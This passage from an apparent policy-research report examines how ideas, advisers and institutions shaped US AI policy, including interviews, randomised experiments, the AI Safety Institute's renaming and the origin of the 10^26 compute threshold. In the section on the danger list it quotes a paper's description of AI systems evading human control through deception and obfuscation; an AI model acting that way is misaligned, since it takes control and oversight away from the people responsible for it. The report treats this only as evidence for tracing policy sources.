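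Interviewers should start with an open question, such as "How did this clause get into the draft?" Opening with "How important was the think tank's memo?" suggests that the memo mattered. After the open question, they can ask about dates and rejected options, and then about the adviser. They should show documents last, because a calendar entry can help an official remember but can also lead the official to build a story around it.

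It is best to interview attendees of the same meeting separately and ask whether they have discussed it since. If they independently remember the same person objecting to a clause, that is stronger evidence than if they all say "the science persuaded us", which they may have agreed to say.

Some disagreements can be checked against records. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the government had probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity on AI. Senator Cruz put the number of AI hires at 150 in a July 2024 letter. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods and may define an AI job differently. Agencies' hiring records could show whether they are.

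### Wei and colleagues on industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They found experts through institutions, public lists of specialists, Google searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and political views. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. Only two interviews were with people from government, a current and a former congressional staffer. Five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation.

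The interviewees named these channels, among others:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
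| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy, meaning that they had turned it against the public interest.

The order of the questions may have affected these counts. Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered most. The table helped people understand the terms and recall channels they might have overlooked, but we can't tell how many would have mentioned agenda-setting unprompted. The researchers also invited additions and revised the table between interviews, so later interviewees saw a somewhat different version.

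The counts also don't measure the strength of each channel. Donations came up in fewer than a third as many interviews as advocacy, but one large donation could matter more than a hundred meetings. The researchers asked whether interviewees had personally seen a channel in use, but the published counts don't separate what they had seen from what they had only heard about.

Some of the testimony gives researchers leads to follow up with other methods. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Public records can confirm both facts, but they can't show that the aide secured the extra seat. The two representatives were Microsoft's chief executive and Bill Gates, and the organisers had obvious reasons to invite Gates anyway.

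The study covers only companies, so it can't show whether they had more influence than AI safety organisations. RAND carried out the study and paid for it with gifts from its supporters. Cruz had questioned RAND's own influence on the executive order. Asking officials about companies, think tanks and donors in the same interview would allow a fairer comparison.

### Surveys of officials and legislators

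Officials are hard to recruit. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, omitted interviews for this reason and acknowledged that policymakers' personal views remained unknown. Surveys take less of an official's time, so they can reach more people.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Because the researchers asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release, they didn't have to rely on officials' memories of their earlier opinions. But they didn't ask who or what had changed officials' minds, and they say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

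Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey with case studies in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, about 2%. They also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, which let them compare legislators' answers with their actions. Deference to academics and other nonpartisan experts helped the parties cooperate. This suggests that who gave the advice mattered as well as its content, but the case studies covered only laws that passed, and experts may have been just as prominent in the debates over bills that failed.

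Other studies are less useful for tracing influence. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous poll of 40 state legislators, 38% of whom were undecided about whether government should use AI more. The poll shows how open they were to persuasion but not who was persuading them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used the Delphi method with European policymakers, researchers and campaigners. Delphi participants usually answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This works well for finding out where experts disagree about the future, but seeing the summary can influence how participants recall past events, so the method is poorly suited to collecting independent accounts of them.

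Officials' accounts can also differ from their actions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued public comments containing data and technical recommendations. It also describes a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. An official can learn from a comment and still leave the rule unchanged, and an agency may discuss a comment mainly to protect its rule in court. A researcher relying only on the survey could easily overestimate how much the comments affected the rules.

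### Ben Buchanan's account of the White House

In a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 9 December 2024, six weeks before leaving the White House, Buchanan said that the chip controls began with a small number of officials (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He named himself, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire. The group believed that computing power was central to AI and that the United States and its partners controlled much of the supply. They took the argument to their superiors, and after a long process the president and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed.

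Part of this account can be checked. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that computing power mattered more than data, so he didn't adopt the view after seeing how the policy turned out. The controls also came out almost two months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have prompted them.

The interviewer, Gregory Allen, pointed out that the published justification for the controls needed to give only the reasons the law required. It focused on China's military use of the chips. Allen asked whether officials had also been thinking about the most advanced AI models. Buchanan said he had long been convinced of their importance, but declined to speak for his colleagues. His answer adds a motive missing from the published justification, but only for himself.

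Buchanan said much less about the origins of Executive Order 14110. He described it as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published in 2022. He did not mention the order's compute threshold or credit any think tank with the order, but this is weak evidence because Allen didn't ask about either. Allen also didn't ask what the administration would have done without Buchanan.

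In the later ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan added Saif Khan and Teddy Collins to the group that had arrived in 2021 with the same convictions. If four colleagues already agreed with him, his absence alone might have changed little. But Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had all worked at CSET, so removing CSET might have affected three of the five. Its effect could therefore have been larger than that of any one of them, unless they would have formed the same views and reached the White House without it.

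The host also asked Buchanan for a "pie chart" of the forces that influence technology policy. Buchanan talked about money, lobbying and corporate interests, and had earlier stressed technical knowledge, but he gave no percentages.

### Errors of memory and motive

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of the hypotheses he held in 2021 "have come true". His 2020 article supports him on computing power, but people who know how something turned out often exaggerate how strongly they expected it. In an experiment the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported in 1975, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An official whose policy succeeded may similarly forget earlier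 doubts and the advisers who recommended something else.

Officials may also exaggerate their own role or, out of loyalty, that of their superiors. Buchanan gave the president and Sullivan "a ton of credit" while he still worked for them. He praised Sullivan again almost a year after leaving, which makes loyalty to a current boss a less convincing explanation. By then he was advising Anthropic, which supports chip controls, and he disclosed this in the interview. That work may have given him a financial reason to describe the controls as a success, though he had supported them long before. He also admitted that he might be giving "too rosy a view" of how often facts win policy arguments.

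A serving official may leave out the most important conversation because it is confidential. Promising anonymity can help, but it makes the answers harder to check. Gaikwad and colleagues identified interviewees by code, and left even the code off the most specific accounts. This protected the speakers, but readers can't compare those accounts with what the same people said elsewhere.

### Influence that officials cannot recall

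Officials may not know where an idea came from, even if they are honest and remember well. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), the sociologist Carol Weiss interviewed 155 people in senior positions at American mental health agencies. Many said they used research, but they could seldom connect a particular study to a particular decision. Findings had reached them gradually through colleagues, conferences and reading, and had changed which problems they noticed and which solutions seemed sensible. Weiss called this "knowledge creep". She used "decision accretion" to describe how policies often build up through many small steps, so that nobody remembers a moment of choice.

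An official might say that no paper influenced an AI rule, even though the official had learned from papers to see AI as a threat to public safety. But if advocates can claim this kind of influence whenever officials don't remember it, no evidence could count against the claim. An interviewer can test it by asking how the official saw the problem at different times and comparing the answers with old speeches and memos. If the official began to use a new framing soon after meeting AI safety researchers, while similar officials who had not met them kept the old one, the researchers probably had some influence. If both groups changed their framing after ChatGPT was released, the researchers may have had no influence.

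### Questions that separate the three channels

The following questions are for an official who adopted a proposal after hearing about it from an adviser at a think tank. Each column gives the answer to expect if that channel made most of the difference.

| Question | Idea | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did you come across the proposal, and why did you take it seriously? | "I read it, and the reasoning convinced me." | "She explained it, and I trust her judgement." | "It came from a think tank we rely on." |
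| What would you have done if a stranger had sent it? | Much the same | Probably ignored it | Ignored it unless the stranger worked for the think tank |
| Which of the adviser's other proposals did you reject? | Several, because the arguments were weak | Hardly any | Hardly any that had the think tank's backing |
| Who would have advised you if she had been unavailable? | Someone else with the same proposal | Nobody, or someone with different advice | One of her colleagues, with the same advice |
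| How would she have reached you without the think tank? | It wouldn't matter, because the proposal was already circulating | Through another job or a mutual friend | She probably wouldn't have |

The interviewer should first find out what the official had planned to do before hearing from the adviser, in case an earlier draft already contained the proposal.

Many officials will give answers from more than one column. For example, an official might say that they would have ignored the proposal from a stranger, but that they have also rejected several of the adviser's weaker ideas. This official probably needed both a good argument and a trusted person to make it, which would be an interaction between the idea and the person.

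Some answers are also stronger evidence than others. To answer the second and fifth questions, the official has to imagine events that never happened, so the answers are easy to invent. The third is about real decisions, and the interviewer can look up the rejected proposals. The fourth can also be partly checked, because the interviewer can find the likely replacement and ask what that person would have recommended.

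## Experiments and natural experiments that change one channel

An experiment can estimate the average effect of who sends the think tank's memo, which an individual official can only guess. The experimenter sends the same memo to many officials, choosing at random who gets it from a stranger and who gets it from a trusted adviser. The two groups should then be alike in other ways, including how much they already cared about the subject, so a large difference in what they do next is probably due to the sender.

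Nobody can assign White House advisers at random, so researchers also look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one channel for reasons unrelated to the outcome. An adviser's sudden death may qualify, but a resignation often doesn't, because officials sometimes resign over the policy being studied. Because the channels interact, even a perfect experiment measures one channel's effect only for a given state of the others.

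### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that changed what politicians knew. The researchers worked with a Brazilian association of municipalities that trains newly elected mayors at a large convention. Of the 1,818 mayors due to attend in 2016, they invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Such letters are cheap, and several randomised trials had found that they work. The other 937 mayors got no invitation but could attend the rest of the convention.

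Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session, compared with under 1% of the others. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached somebody in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and divided the difference in adoption by the difference in attendance. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading, because the mayors who attended were younger and better educated. A 10.3-point effect on the 38% of invited mayors who attended corresponds to a gap of about 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups. The division is valid only if the invitation had no effect on mayors who skipped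 the session. This may not be quite true, since those mayors later got an email with a link to a summary, though few people clicked on it.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. Tax officials had less reason than mayors to flatter the researchers, and their answers produced almost the same estimate.

A companion experiment with 764 local officials makes it more plausible that research can change politicians' minds. Participants received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and gave up an average of about $36 worth to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved further when the study was larger, although about a quarter did not change their estimates.

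The tax experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of ideas, mainly because an experienced instructor presented the findings at a convention run by an organisation the mayors trusted, and the invitation mentioned Columbia and Harvard. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an idea with strong institutional support. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that mayors might respond differently to a think tank, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

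A briefing on an AI proposal would probably have a smaller effect. A Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters without persuading a legislature, and few people object to them. A compute threshold imposes costs on powerful companies, and no randomised trials show that it prevents harm. The Brazilian result is better as evidence that a lack of information can hold back a policy than as a forecast of how many legislators a briefing on AI would persuade.

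### The early deaths of leading scientists

The best evidence on the contribution of individuals comes from medicine and biology. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The researchers used software that groups papers by content to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, and compared how publication changed in each group after the deaths.

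Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which is too small to distinguish confidently from no change. Within five years, the extra papers by everyone else made up for the co-authors' lost output.

The number of these newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's own research. Each death mainly changed who worked in the subfield and the direction of their research, but an analyst who looked only at former collaborators would conclude that it had badly damaged the subfield.

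A scientist who expects to die can choose successors, so long illnesses are less convincing natural experiments than sudden deaths. Of the 452 scientists, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly. The main results held in both groups, though the estimates were less precise, and the matched subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), an earlier study of 112 unexpected deaths, found that collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. This drop may be smaller than the one in the study of the 452 scientists because it covers all of a collaborator's work, and some collaborators may have switched to other subjects.

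These results suggest that losing a prominent AI safety researcher might hurt close colleagues while making room for people with other ideas. They are less informative about government advisers. Any qualified scientist can enter a subfield, but a White House post has one holder, and senior officials choose the next one. They might pick somebody with the same views, so that little changes, or use the vacancy to change the policy. With 452 deaths, differences between individual cases tend to average out. AI policy has had only a few advisers as senior as Ben Buchanan, and most leave for political or career reasons.

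### Dismissed scientists and bombed universities

Comparing the effects of people and institutions requires a separate shock to each. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used two from German history. Starting in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Some universities lost mostly people and others mostly buildings, so Waldinger could estimate how each loss affected scientific output.

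A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage, because they had attracted other successful scientists.

The Nazis did not choose which scientists to dismiss by how much research they produced, so the dismissals are useful for estimating the effect of losing people. The main threat to the comparison is that the departments that lost the most people may have differed from the rest in other ways, and may have suffered more from other Nazi policies. Bombing has a similar problem, since universities in badly damaged cities also had to cope with ruined housing and transport. It is also unclear whether losing 10% of the staff is comparable to losing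 10% of the buildings. Research on advanced AI needs expensive computers, so losing equipment might harm it more than it harmed German science.

More importantly for AI policy, buildings are only a small part of an institution. A bombed university kept its name, its rules and its ability to hire, and these may have helped it recover. A test of how much RAND matters as an institution would measure what its researchers could achieve with the same colleagues and salaries but without RAND's name and access to officials. Waldinger's result is more relevant to the choice of a think tank's first director, who may affect the institution for years by attracting other good researchers.

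### The US AI Safety Institute after 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, seems at first to offer a similar test. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, though he indicated that the centre would not abandon safety. It would become industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

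Much of the old structure remained. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. The centre's tasks included making voluntary agreements with AI developers, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed such agreements in August 2024, and both said in September 2025 that they were still working with the centre. The centre also published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that month, so testing continued, with more attention to foreign competitors. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards and had reason to encourage that interpretation.

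Continuity at the US centre was weaker in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Other staff left too. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

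By then it also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the whole federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's page of that name describes the centre's role in almost the same words as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" instead of "AI". Since the centre had stopped publishing its results in the meantime, this official description is poor evidence that its work had stayed the same.

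An investigator could learn more from staff lists, the terms of the agreements and the test procedures themselves. What each would show depends on what else had changed:

| What continues | When it is most informative | Channel it supports | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff test for the same dangers | New leaders have other priorities | People | Nobody has got round to cancelling the tests |
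| Companies submit their models for testing | The officials who negotiated the agreements have left | Institution | Companies want the government's goodwill |
| The centre uses the same methods | The staff who designed them have left | Idea | Replacing the methods would cost too much |
| Former staff use the methods in new jobs | The centre has dropped them | People | Their new employers used them already |

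The table also suggests what to look for when something ends. For example, if companies stopped submitting models as soon as a trusted official left, the agreements probably depended more on that person than on the centre. Testing this with the known departures would require a record of who left and what stopped afterwards.

### Why a change of government is a poor experiment

Between January and June 2025, the institute came under a new president and commerce secretary and was given new priorities and a new mandate. AI models were also becoming more capable. If it then dropped a test, an investigator could not tell whether this was because the people who understood the test had left, the mandate had changed, or officials had become less concerned about the danger.

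Continuity is just as hard to interpret. The Trump administration may have kept the centre because Biden's officials had built something durable, or because it wanted to test Chinese models. The 10^26 figure survived the end of Biden's order, but many people who supported it also continued their careers, which makes it hard to separate the idea's influence from theirs.

Comparing the American centre with a similar one elsewhere could help separate the effects of political change from wider trends. Britain is the obvious choice, but it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government. The move away from the word "safety" was therefore not only Trump's doing, although British ministers may have been trying to please Washington. Since each country can influence the other, we can't use Britain to infer what would have happened to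 the American institute without Trump.

The change of directors in 2026 is a somewhat better experiment, because the president, the parent agency and the official mandate stayed the same. An investigator could compare what the centre tested and published before, during and after Fall's three months as director. But Fall may have resigned because of the same pressures that ended publication, in which case his departure was not an independent cause.

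Two former officials told the Associated Press, whose article ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that arrangement began in the autumn, it cannot explain why publication had stopped by August, although earlier pressure from the White House might.

The 2026 renaming is a cleaner test of the effect of a name than the 2025 one, because Lutnick chose the 2025 name to announce a change of direction, while the 2026 name followed a government-wide change of vocabulary that had little to do with the centre's work. But the new reporting arrangement came at about the same time, so an investigator would still have to separate the effects of the two changes.

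### Randomised briefings for legislators

A planned experiment could avoid many of these problems. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, many of whom will vote on AI bills. Researchers could take a large group of them, brief a random half on a proposal, such as requiring companies to report serious AI accidents, and brief the other half on an unrelated subject. Both halves would then get equal attention from experts.

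To separate the channels, researchers could independently vary whether the briefing contains the proposal, whether the legislator already knows the presenter, and whether the cover names the think tank that helped to write the briefing. This would give eight groups, one for each combination of idea, person and institution, so researchers could observe all the combinations that an analyst normally has to imagine. They could also test whether a familiar presenter makes more difference when the briefing contains the proposal. Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many legislators as detecting an average effect of the same size.

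Low attendance is likely to be the main practical problem. Suppose 30% of legislators would support the proposal without a briefing, and attending one raises this to 40%. If everyone invited attended, the study would need about 350 legislators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 38% attended, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups would shrink to 3.8 percentage points, and each group would need about 2,350 legislators. That might be possible across state legislatures, but not in Congress, which has 535 voting members.

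Legislators who hear about the proposal may also pass it on to colleagues in the other group, which would make the experiment underestimate its effect. Assigning whole states to one group or the other would reduce this problem but leave only 50 units to compare. Researchers would also need to look at each legislator's questions in hearings, amendments and sponsored bills, because a chamber passes or rejects a bill only once.

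An advocacy group that does not want to withhold a briefing from half of its audience could brief everyone on its proposal, but choose at random which half to brief before the legislative session and which half afterwards. This would be fair when the group has too few experts to brief everyone at once, and it would measure the effect of the earlier briefing during the session.

### Lotteries for fellowships

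To separate the effect of a fellowship from the effect of selection, a programme such as Horizon's could accept its strongest applicants, reject unqualified ones, and draw lots among the rest. Lottery winners and losers would have had similar skills and opinions on average when they applied, so later differences between the two groups would be due to the fellowship or to luck.

Small programmes would need to combine results from several rounds of admissions. Suppose that a lottery assigns 30 places among 60 equally qualified applicants, and that three years later 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers work in AI policy. The 95% confidence interval around the 20-point difference would be about 25 points either way, so the result could easily be chance. Pooling five such lotteries would reduce the margin to about 11 points.

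Some losers would find other fellowships, which would make the difference between winners and losers smaller. If the programme's donors wanted to know its counterfactual effect, this smaller difference would still be the right measure, since those people would have found another route without the programme. But it would provide little evidence about whether fellowships in general matter, because the losers who found one would have had much the same experience as the winners.

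To measure the effect on legislation, the programme could hold another lottery among congressional offices that had asked for a fellow, then compare the bills and amendments of the offices that got one with those of the offices that didn't. Offices would have to state their plans for AI legislation before the draw, so that researchers could check whether a fellow had changed them. Each office would also have to agree to take any suitable fellow. Otherwise a senator could turn people down until a like-minded one arrived, which would bring back the selection problem.

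## Where the US threshold of 10^26 operations came from

Anyone who wants to know where the 10^26 threshold came from has to work from documents, because nobody can test whether a different paper or adviser in the autumn of 2023 would have led to a different figure. Three documents contain the figure: the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, Jeff Alstott's written testimony, and Executive Order 14110. Others from the same year set a different threshold or described it differently, which helps show how much choice the drafters had.

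### Proposals before the order

In April 2023 people who wanted a compute threshold had not settled on a figure. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed controlling exports of models trained with more than some amount of compute, such as the amount $1 billion could buy. At the price in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, $1 billion would buy about 10^27. Muehlhauser also favoured licences for large clusters of chips and for the most advanced models, and said none of the ideas were his own.

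*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned memo, proposed licences for training runs above 10^27 "bit operations", which it placed just beyond the frontier at the time. It dates from April 2023 or later, because it links to a scientific paper from that month. The memo doesn't define the unit, but American chip export rules of the time multiplied each operation by the number of bits it handled. By that method, 10^27 bit operations on 16-bit numbers would be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations.

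The memo and Alstott's testimony five months later share a 20-word passage ending "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". Alstott was sharing a licensing plan with congressional staff in April, and the memo may be that plan. But a colleague could also have written the memo, and Alstott could have borrowed the passage from it.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 operations as an example twice in an appendix, once as the amount of compute above which any broadly capable model might be dangerous, and once as a cut-off below which developers could be exempt. They also discussed other options, such as a threshold that falls as algorithms improve, or one tied to the most capable model already shown to be safe. On 21 July, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about models more powerful than the current frontier. The commitments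 named GPT-4 as part of that frontier but contained no compute figure.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Where the line falls | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Muehlhauser | What $1 billion can buy | 10^27 |
| April or later | Unsigned memo | 10^27 bit operations | 6 × 10^25 |
| Early July | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 FLOP, as an example | 10^26 |
| 21 July | Company commitments | More powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals | None given |
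| 19 September | Alstott's written testimony | 10^26 operations | 10^26 |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | 10^26 |

If Alstott wrote the memo, he changed both his number and his unit between the spring and September. The paper came out in between, so it could have supplied his new figure. He could also have converted his own number and rounded it, since the nearest power of ten to 6 × 10^25 is 10^26.

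The senators did not hear the 10^26 figure at the hearing, because Alstott gave it only in his written statement. According to the transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he suggested a threshold "several times larger than any AI system made today". Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations and doubted that senators could draft a bill from them. If Alstott influenced the White House, he probably did it some other way, perhaps through former colleagues, since another witness mentioned that the two of them had recently left government.

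### Four explanations

White House drafters may have taken the number from the paper, or a former official such as Alstott may have recommended it to them. AI companies may instead have negotiated a threshold they could accept. Or the drafters may have started with GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and moved up to the next power of ten as an easy way to turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a number.

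These explanations overlap, partly because people at AI companies helped write the paper. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six leading authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to the paper, being listed as an author did not imply agreement with everything in it, so their involvement doesn't prove that the companies approved of 10^26. But company staff had already had the chance to see any number taken from the paper.

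The paper also had a connection to the White House, since Tantum Collins, who co-wrote it, appears to be the Teddy Collins whom Ben Buchanan named among his White House colleagues. The other explanations also involve people with company ties. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board when he published his list, and Jason Matheny, Alstott's boss at RAND, was later one of the trustees who oversee the company.

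The companies had reasons to like such a threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023). A threshold above every existing model would not have affected any product already on sale. It is therefore plausible that the companies negotiated the figure, but the July commitments don't include it, and they would have been an obvious place for it.

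### Why the matching number is weak evidence

Likelihood ratios need explanations that exclude one another, so the comparison below covers only the main route by which the figure reached the draft. The probabilities are invented, and each explanation starts at 25%:

| Main route | Chance the order says 10^26 | Probability after the number | Chance of the similar danger list | Probability after both |
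|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters took it from the paper | 0.9 | 32% | 0.4 | 52% |
| A former official recommended it | 0.9 | 32% | 0.2 | 26% |
| Companies negotiated it | 0.5 | 18% | 0.2 | 14% |
| Drafters worked up from GPT-4 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.1 | 7% |

The paper and Alstott both proposed 10^26, so the matching number doesn't help show which of them was the source. It is only weak evidence that the drafters followed the paper rather than working independently, because the estimated chance of their choosing 10^26 is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Independent drafters who started from GPT-4 might have chosen 5 × 10^25, 10^27 or a sum of money, but 10^26 was an obvious choice. Someone who thinks it was very obvious might raise the 0.5 to 0.8, which would lower the ratio to about 1.1 to 1.

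A less round number would have been much more useful as evidence. If the figure in both the paper and the order had been 3.7 × 10^25, the chance of an independent match might have been 1 in 100, and the ratio would have been 90.

The order's list of dangers is better evidence. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". In AGORA's copy of the order, the definition of a dual-use foundation model lists all of these except disinformation, in the same sequence. The last is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

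Two people could easily think of weapons and cyberattacks independently. The companies' July commitments also mentioned systems that lower the barriers to acquiring weapons, so that part of the order may have come from there. But the wording about deception is unusual, and it is hard to believe the drafters came up with it on their own. Somebody who had read the paper, or helped to write it, probably contributed to the definition.

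This doesn't settle where the number came from. The list is near the start of the paper and the number is in an appendix, so a drafter could have borrowed one and chosen the other separately. The list therefore still has a chance of 0.1 under the last explanation in the table, rather than one near zero.

Two other numbers in the order are evidence against the paper being the source. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. Neither number is in the paper's appendix or Alstott's testimony, so the drafters either had another source or did some of the calculations themselves. If the chance of finding such extra figures was 30% when the drafters took the main number from the paper and 50% when they didn't, the probability that the paper was the source would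 fall from 52% to 40%. The paper would still be the leading explanation, but by a modest margin that depends on guesses.

Dated drafts would be more informative than any of this. A June 2023 draft containing 10^26 would rule out both the published paper and the testimony as the source of the number. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, but confidential advice can remain closed until 2037.

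### The reporting mechanism

The evidence that RAND's leaders influenced the order is stronger for its legal mechanism than for its threshold. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April 2023, Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order used the same law to require much the same reports. The unsigned memo had also cited the relevant provision, section 705, and described its use for AI as novel but credible.

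That use was unusual. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The order called for ongoing reports instead.

However, a White House lawyer might have found section 705 without help. The administration wanted information from companies and did not want to wait for Congress, which left few options. When the institute reviewed the existing laws that might apply, it ranked the Defense Production Act first. A reasonable likelihood ratio for the match might be 2 in favour of outside advice, about the same as for the matching number. The July paper was not the original source of the mechanism, because Matheny had proposed it in April.

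RAND's staff were also promoting a broader plan. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) summarised Matheny's call in August for oversight of hardware, training and deployment. The unsigned memo and Alstott's testimony cover nearly the same three stages. The order required reports about hardware and training but created no licence for deployment.

### Did the order capture all six of Alstott's recommendations?

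In the September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The only support is a footnote inviting readers to compare the two documents. A comparison gives a different result:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check customers running very large computations | Required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, and proposed rules on cloud providers' foreign customers | Partial |
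| Require developers of models above 10^26 operations to protect them from theft | Required companies to report what protection they had | Partial, with the same figure |
| Have independent assessors check models before and during training and before release, and hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report the results of safety tests | Very little |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing comparable in section 4, which covers AI safety | None |
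| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to check their customers | Encouraged customer screening, and made federally funded researchers use suppliers that follow the guidelines | Partial |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same approach for screening sequences, without setting a length | Partial |

The order addressed five of the six subjects in some form but adopted none of the recommendations in full. It differed most from the third, an assessment that Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. He said that models could be held back until their developers fixed any safety problems. Under the order, a company that reported alarming test results could still release its model.

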